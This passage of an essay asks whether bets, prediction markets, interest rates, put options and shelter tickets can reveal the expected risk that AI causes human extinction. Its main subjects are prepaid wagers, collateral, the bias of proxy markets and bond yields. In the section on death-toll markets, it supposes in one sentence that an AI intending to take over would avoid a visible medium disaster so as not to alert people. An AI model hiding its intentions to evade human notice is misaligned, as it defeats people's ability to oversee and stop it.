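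The lender can ask for collateral, but if the pessimist puts up her savings, she is locking up money again. A house is better because she can mortgage it and keep living there, as the writer Gwern pointed out under Jones's post on Econlib. She gives up little by pledging something she would have kept anyway. Colbourn made a similar point about his investments. He gave humanity roughly even odds of lasting more than five years, so he planned to keep about half of what he had regardless.

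This is a reasonable answer for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% and still has a future to save for. It helps someone at 95% less, because they would rather sell the house and spend all the money. Collateral is therefore most expensive for the people who have the most to gain from a prepaid bet.

Even if the borrower is willing and has a house to offer as security, the contract may be unenforceable. Colbourn offered a property but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the agreement. Leaving the money with a third party requires one whom both sides trust. Automated contracts in cryptocurrency would need collateral worth far more than the debt, in case the price of the coins collapsed. The deal with bruce instead used a deed in which Colbourn promises a future gift if enough people are alive, so that nobody has to ask a judge to enforce a wager. bruce published the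 template for others to use but warned that it was no guarantee.

Grilo relied on Colbourn's word. He would otherwise have kept the money in a global stock fund, which he expected to grow by about 20% after inflation over the period. Full repayment would double his money, so he needed at least a 60% chance of being repaid to do as well as the fund. He guessed the chance was 90%, partly because Colbourn cared about the cause that had received the money. He also expected the world to look no more dangerous in 2027 than in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more tempted to spend the repayment on a last effort to stop AI.

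Colbourn rejected the suggestion that he might as well spend everything and default, saying that only "an immoral sociopath" would do it. He may well intend to pay, but that makes the bet worse for him, because he has to make sure he will have the money.

### Would a sincere pessimist borrow?

Caplan ends his 2026 post by accusing AI pessimists of not taking their own view seriously. If they did, he argues, they would obviously be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the last years, and he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. His colleague Tyler Cowen has made a similar challenge.

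The accusation has some force against someone who is nearly certain that extinction will come soon. If she thinks there is a 90% chance of extinction before 2030, and can borrow until then at 12%, she expects to repay about 15 cents for every dollar she receives. It would be odd for her to show no interest in such a loan.

Few people have beliefs like these, though. Someone may be 95% sure that AI will eventually kill everyone and still give it only a 20% chance of happening in the next ten years. Spread over the decade, that is a risk of 2.2% a year, which would make a personal loan at 12% feel like one at a little under 10%. Most people who don't want the loan at 12% wouldn't be persuaded by that difference.

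Ordinary personal loans also suit this bet poorly because repayment starts within weeks. If the world ended shortly before the last instalment, the borrower would already have repaid almost all of the loan. Balloon loans avoid this by deferring most of the repayment to the end, but lenders mostly reserve them for people with land to mortgage. A person who puts the risk of extinction by 2030 at 60% and borrows to the limit also faces, by her own estimate, a 40% chance of surviving and being financially ruined.

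Colbourn is the most useful test of Caplan's theory because he has tried to do what Caplan recommends. Under Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman told him that he had made a bad bet, because he could have borrowed $10,000 and repaid around $15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income. The loans he could get used his cryptocurrency as security and charged about 10% interest a year, which might rise above 15%, and they could force him to sell in a crash. Several people under the same post offered to bet against him, one of them for a six-figure sum. Colbourn wrote that he was discussing more bets of about the size of Grilo's, but that it was proving difficult to guarantee repayment. Colbourn, at least, was sincere but had trouble getting others to trust that he would repay them.

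For most pessimists, then, a lack of large debts is weak evidence of what they believe. It would be stronger evidence in the case of someone who was sure of extinction within three or four years, owned a house outright and had never looked into mortgaging it.

### A few private bets are not a price

Stein-Perlman also argued that a market in these bets would have given Colbourn much better terms than two for one. Another commenter replied that no such market exists, and the terms are good evidence for this. Caplan offered two for one in both 2017 and 2026, although AI had improved enormously in between and the time to the deadline had shrunk by two-thirds. Because the payout stayed the same over a shorter period, the implied interest rate almost quadrupled. In a working market, the people who wanted to bet against Colbourn would have competed by asking for less.

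These bets can't easily produce a market price for extinction risk, because the value of each one depends on who made it. A YES share on an exchange is identical whoever sells it, but the value of a promise from Colbourn depends on his assets, his honesty and how frightened he will be in December 2027. A stranger who wanted to buy Grilo's side of the bet would have to investigate all three. Even then, the price would also reflect the interest rate and the value Colbourn places on publicity, and nobody could separate these from his reliability by looking at the price alone. The bets also come from the few pessimists alarmed enough to accept such terms, so an average of them would leave out everyone who thinks the risk is 5%.

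An exchange could make the pessimists' promises to repay identical by guaranteeing them. To do so safely, it would have to hold enough of each pessimist's money to cover her debt, which would remove her reason to bet. The optimists would accept the same return as on any other safe loan, whatever they believed about extinction. The exchange would then be quoting an interest rate, as Hanson told Yudkowsky in 2007 that it would.

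## Can a market on something else reveal the risk?

Many questions that bear on extinction can be settled while people are still alive, so traders who answer them correctly can be paid. Markets on some of these proxy questions already exist, including play-money markets on AI accidents and the market for US government bonds. But a trader's payout depends only on the proxy question, so estimating the risk of extinction from the price requires a further assumption, which the market does not test.

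### Counting the smaller disasters

Scrooge McDuck, the Manifold user who finds extinction prices uninformative, has opened a series of markets on how many people AI will kill. The sizes of plagues, wars and financial crashes roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size cuts the chance by the same factor. McDuck suggests starting from the assumption that AI death tolls do too. Traders would price the death tolls that survivors could count, and anyone could then extend the curve to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone.

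The extrapolation is very sensitive to small price differences. Suppose a share that pays $1 if an AI disaster kills at least 1,000 people costs 20 cents, and one for at least 100,000 deaths costs 5 cents. The chance then halves with each tenfold increase in deaths. Eight billion deaths is nearly five more tenfold increases away, so if that pattern continues, the chance of extinction is 0.17%. If the second share cost 8 cents, the estimate would be 0.85%, about five times higher. The cost of waiting for a payout could easily produce that 3-cent difference.

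Extinction may also not lie on the curve. Some people who expect AI to kill everyone think a few will die in self-driving cars, and then everyone will die at once. McDuck doubts that they know enough to depart so far from the usual pattern. That is a fair challenge, but prices in the death-toll markets can't show who is right. An AI that intended to take over would have good reason to avoid killing a thousand people first, since that would alert everyone else. Both sides should therefore expect a low price on medium-sized disasters.

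Even when survivors can count the deaths, a market needs a rule for deciding which ones to attribute to AI. One trader asked about a pandemic that kills more than ten million people after a laboratory uses AI to design the pathogen. McDuck hadn't decided, but would lean towards counting it if the AI's work explained why the disease was so infectious, and against if the staff had made an obvious blunder. Simpler questions avoid this ambiguity but are less relevant to extinction. Another forum user offered to bet that AI would kill more than 0.001 people per 100,000, or about 80 people in a world of eight billion, by 2050.

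### Betting on what might save us

Simon Lermen, who works on AI safety, proposed that pessimists bet on protective policies, such as a federal moratorium on data centres or an agreement between the US and China on advanced AI. A pessimist who buys YES on a moratorium loses her stake if it fails, but she then expects to have less time to spend money anyway. If it passes, she collects her winnings and expects to live longer. She should therefore accept odds that other people would refuse. The person on the other side only has to believe that the moratorium won't pass, and doesn't need an opinion about extinction.

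One reply was that money might matter most when the policies are only just adequate, because the danger is over if excellent policies pass and money can't help if nothing comes close to passing. This objection applies to someone who wants to spend her winnings on reducing the risk, but Lermen was thinking of what the money would buy for its owner. Another reply pointed out that a $100 bet on a moratorium is also a $100 reward for anyone who can block it, and that the pessimist can't spend the $100 on campaigning while the bet is open.

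For anyone trying to learn the risk of extinction, the more important reply was that these bets would distort the market's estimate of whether the policy will pass. The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let E be the event and X be extinction before the market settles. A trader who would otherwise have saved her stake neither gains nor loses in the worlds that end, so she considers only the others. Her fair price is the probability of E given survival:

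P(E | not X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X | E)) / (1 − P(X))

If the risk of extinction is 10%, but 5% if E happens, the fair price of a contract on E is 0.95/0.90, or 1.056, times the true probability of E. A contract on a moratorium with a 20% chance of passing would then be worth about 21 cents. When E is extinction itself, P(X | E) is 1 and the price is zero, which is the extreme case of this bias.

The effect is tiny on short contracts. A LessWrong post works through a market on whether China would invade Taiwan in 2025, with YES at 9 cents. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so an invasion would delay AI. In the post's example, there is a 15% chance of human-level AI by the end of that year and a 20% chance of doom if it arrives, for a total risk of 3%. An invasion would cut this to 0.2%. YES should then cost 0.27 cents more, or 9.27 cents. Waiting a year for the payout, when money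 could earn 5% elsewhere, lowers the price by more than that.

The effect is larger when the contract is long and the trader is very worried. If she puts the risk at 60% overall but 20% with a moratorium, she should pay twice the moratorium's true probability. A price of 40 cents could come from traders like her who give the moratorium a 20% chance, or from traders who think AI is harmless and give it a 40% chance. Telling these apart requires an independent estimate of the moratorium's chances, which is what the market was supposed to provide. Sometimes even the direction of the bias is unclear. A new AI safety law could be a sign that the government is careful, or that something has just frightened it.

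The formula also distorts the death-toll curve. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing at least 100 million people, half of these disasters kill everyone before the market settles, and there is no other risk of extinction. The share should sell for 0.10 × 0.5/0.95, or 5.3 cents, about half the true probability. The distortion grows as the death toll approaches the whole population, so the prices would not follow a power law even if AI deaths did.

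### Feast or famine

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has a bet with Caplan on the economic effects of AI that covers both a boom and a collapse. Caplan published the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is plausibly at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Both sums are in constant dollars, and Caplan is the judge.

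At these odds, Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either extreme is one in six. To reach the upper extreme by 2044, the world economy would have to grow by about 7% a year. But the bet is void if either man dies first, so extinction would cancel it, and the odds apply only if both men are alive to settle it.

The bet also combines a boom and a collapse because Karnofsky hasn't decided which is more likely. Caplan agreed to count goods that AI systems make for their own purposes, outside the human economy, so a world in which people had lost control of AI could settle the bet the same way as one in which everyone was rich. To get a risk of extinction from the one-in-six threshold, we would need to know how much of that probability came from collapse, and how often a collapse of that size would kill the remaining people. The bet wasn't designed to measure either, but it is a useful test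 of Caplan's expectation that AI will change the economy as slowly as electricity did.

### What interest rates might show

The bond market is much larger. In a post that uses data to the end of 2022, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected powerful AI soon, long-term real interest rates would be high, whether they expected it to enrich people or kill them. People who expect to be either far richer or dead in ten years have less reason to save, so rates have to rise to attract lenders.

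A standard equation, the Ramsey rule, sums this up:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future (including for the chance of dying), *g* is the growth rate, and *σ* is how strongly people prefer steady spending. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1%, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds roughly 1 percentage point to *ρ*. If everyone expected a 50% risk over the next ten years, rates would rise by about 7 percentage points, while a 5% risk would add only about half a point.

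At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either powerful AI was probably decades away or the bond market was badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. They also argued that share prices couldn't provide the same evidence, because a high price for a chipmaker can reflect hopes for safe AI but not fears of unsafe AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), an academic version, developed the argument. By January 2025 they had put "real interest rates" in the title, according to Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025).

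Chow and colleagues' evidence that fear of death reduces saving comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues found almost no evidence on existential risk itself. They also note that economists expect a disaster with survivors to lower real rates, because people save more to prepare for it. The growth half of the argument is also in question. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model of Maresca's, one-year rates rose to between 10% and 16%.

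In a comment on the original post, Yudkowsky objected that nobody can profit from correcting the bond market. Suppose a trader knows that everyone will die in 2030. To make money by betting on higher rates, she needs other traders to become convinced early enough to push rates up while she can still spend the profit. Yudkowsky thinks this won't happen, because people rarely agree about what is coming in two to four years. Professional traders also have little incentive to bet on doom, because they would be fired if it didn't come and would die with everyone else if it did.

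Other commenters thought extinction might come more slowly. If AI first brought rapid growth along with wars or terrorism, interest rates would rise and traders could collect before anything worse happened. That is possible, but they would be paid for predicting the growth and the violence, not extinction.

Yudkowsky seems right about the trader's profits, but interest rates don't depend only on people seeking a profit from bonds. If enough households stopped saving because they expected to die soon, rates would rise anyway. The bond market would then be something like a poll, weighted by wealth, of how many people have changed their plans because they expect extinction soon. It would be a poor poll, since pension funds hold many of the bonds and must plan to pay pensions in 2050 whatever their managers believe.

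### Rates have since gone up

The American 10-year real yield, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, reached 2.92% on November 16, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). In August the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). If fear of extinction explained the whole increase in the 10-year yield, the implied risk would be about 12% over the decade.

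Few analysts mention extinction as a cause of the rise in bond yields. Enna blames inflation from the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, describes similar increases across major economies as AI companies and governments sell more bonds. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term American yields to AI, mostly because investors expect more growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

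Even that share is disputed. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, long-term yields barely moved. Brooks (2026) took this as evidence that government deficits were responsible, in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. One week's trading can't settle the matter, but the disagreement shows how hard it would be to detect a modest fear of extinction in yields. The day before the August auction, the Treasury announced that it would buy back more of its long-term debt, and 30-year yields briefly fell by 0.09 percentage points. An extra 1% risk of extinction over a decade would move them by about as much.

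The bond market can rule out some extreme possibilities. With real yields near 3%, it is hard to believe that most investors expect to die within ten years and are saving less as a result, though hardly anyone thought this anyway.

### Cowen's puts and Yglesias's Nvidia shares

One version of Cowen's challenge to pessimists requires no borrowing. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options and keep the rest of their money invested as usual. A put is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash.

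Cowen was replying to the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees some risk that it kills everyone. Chivers argued that betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include a period of "great worry and catastrophe" during which the puts would pay. He thinks the worriers' failure to buy puts suggests that, deep down, they don't expect things to go so badly.

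Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how likely that period is. Suppose $5,000 of puts would pay $100,000 in a panic. A pessimist puts the risk of extinction at 2% a year and thinks there is a 50% chance that a stock market panic would come first. That adds $1,000 a year to her expected payout. But the sellers of puts charge for taking on risk, so buyers usually lose money on average. She should buy if ordinary crashes would return an average of $4,500 of her $5,000, but not if they would return only $3,000. The payout is also useful only if she sells in time and has something worth doing with the money in the months that remain.

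The calculation is more favourable to Cowen for someone who expects several frightening accidents before extinction. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a similar trade worked for Covid, when Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, reported large profits from noticing the danger before other investors. The disagreement is largely over whether investors would notice the danger from AI in time.

Investors were not very alarmed in September 2026, when insiders at Anthropic had just warned that AI could destroy humanity. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked analysts whether investors cared. An analyst at S&P answered "No." Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the danger was, if anything, good for AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to buy AI to defend themselves. A put gains value when the share price falls, so a warning that raises share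 prices doesn't help someone who owns one.

*The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (Yglesias, 2026) gives a simpler reason for the missing puts. People worried about AI safety mostly give bullish investment advice. They told Yglesias to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off. Some recommend out-of-the-money calls on index funds, which pay if the market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and might kill everyone, but only the first belief has much to do with what to buy. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble.

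This answers the charge of insincerity fairly well, since these people do invest according to what they believe. It also means their investments reveal little about the size of the risk. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, someone who gives it an 85% chance, and an optimist who gives it none could all own Nvidia. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

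A fall in AI shares would also be ambiguous. Brooks notes that investors in the November sell-off were worried about tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. These resemble the policies that Lermen's pessimist would bet on, so her puts on AI companies might pay off because the world had become safer.

### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's tickets to a stocked shelter would keep their value in a disaster that made money worthless. A ticket's price should be roughly the chance of a disaster in which the shelter helps, multiplied by the value of a place in the shelter when it happens. Nobody knows that value, but comparing the prices of two kinds of ticket could cancel it out. If a ticket valid in any disaster cost $1,000 and one valid only in an AI disaster cost $300, traders would be putting AI's share of these disasters at about 30%, as long as a place was worth the same in each.

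A buyer pays for a shelter only as protection against disasters that the shelter would survive. To get the risk of extinction from the price, someone would also have to estimate how many disasters the shelter would not survive.

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong accepts that shelter tickets might let winners collect. But he doubts that the tickets would correct people who underestimate the danger, because these traders lose nothing before the disaster. Even in a disaster, someone who sold her ticket suffers for the mistake only if the shelter honours its tickets and the people outside fare worse than those inside.

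Armstrong prefers markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving a nuclear power, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These happen repeatedly and leave people alive, so traders who underestimate the risk would lose money as regularly as those who overestimate it. The prices should become more accurate over time.

For meteors, we can estimate the chance of a disaster from the number of near misses, mostly using geometry. The Moon's orbit is about 60 times as wide as the Earth, so a rock that comes within it has roughly a one in 3,600 chance of hitting us, or slightly more because of gravity. There is no such ratio for wars or AI. A near miss involving AI could mean that the next failure will be worse, or it could frighten governments into preventing that failure. Even if a market correctly predicted the number of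 near misses, we would not know which to expect.
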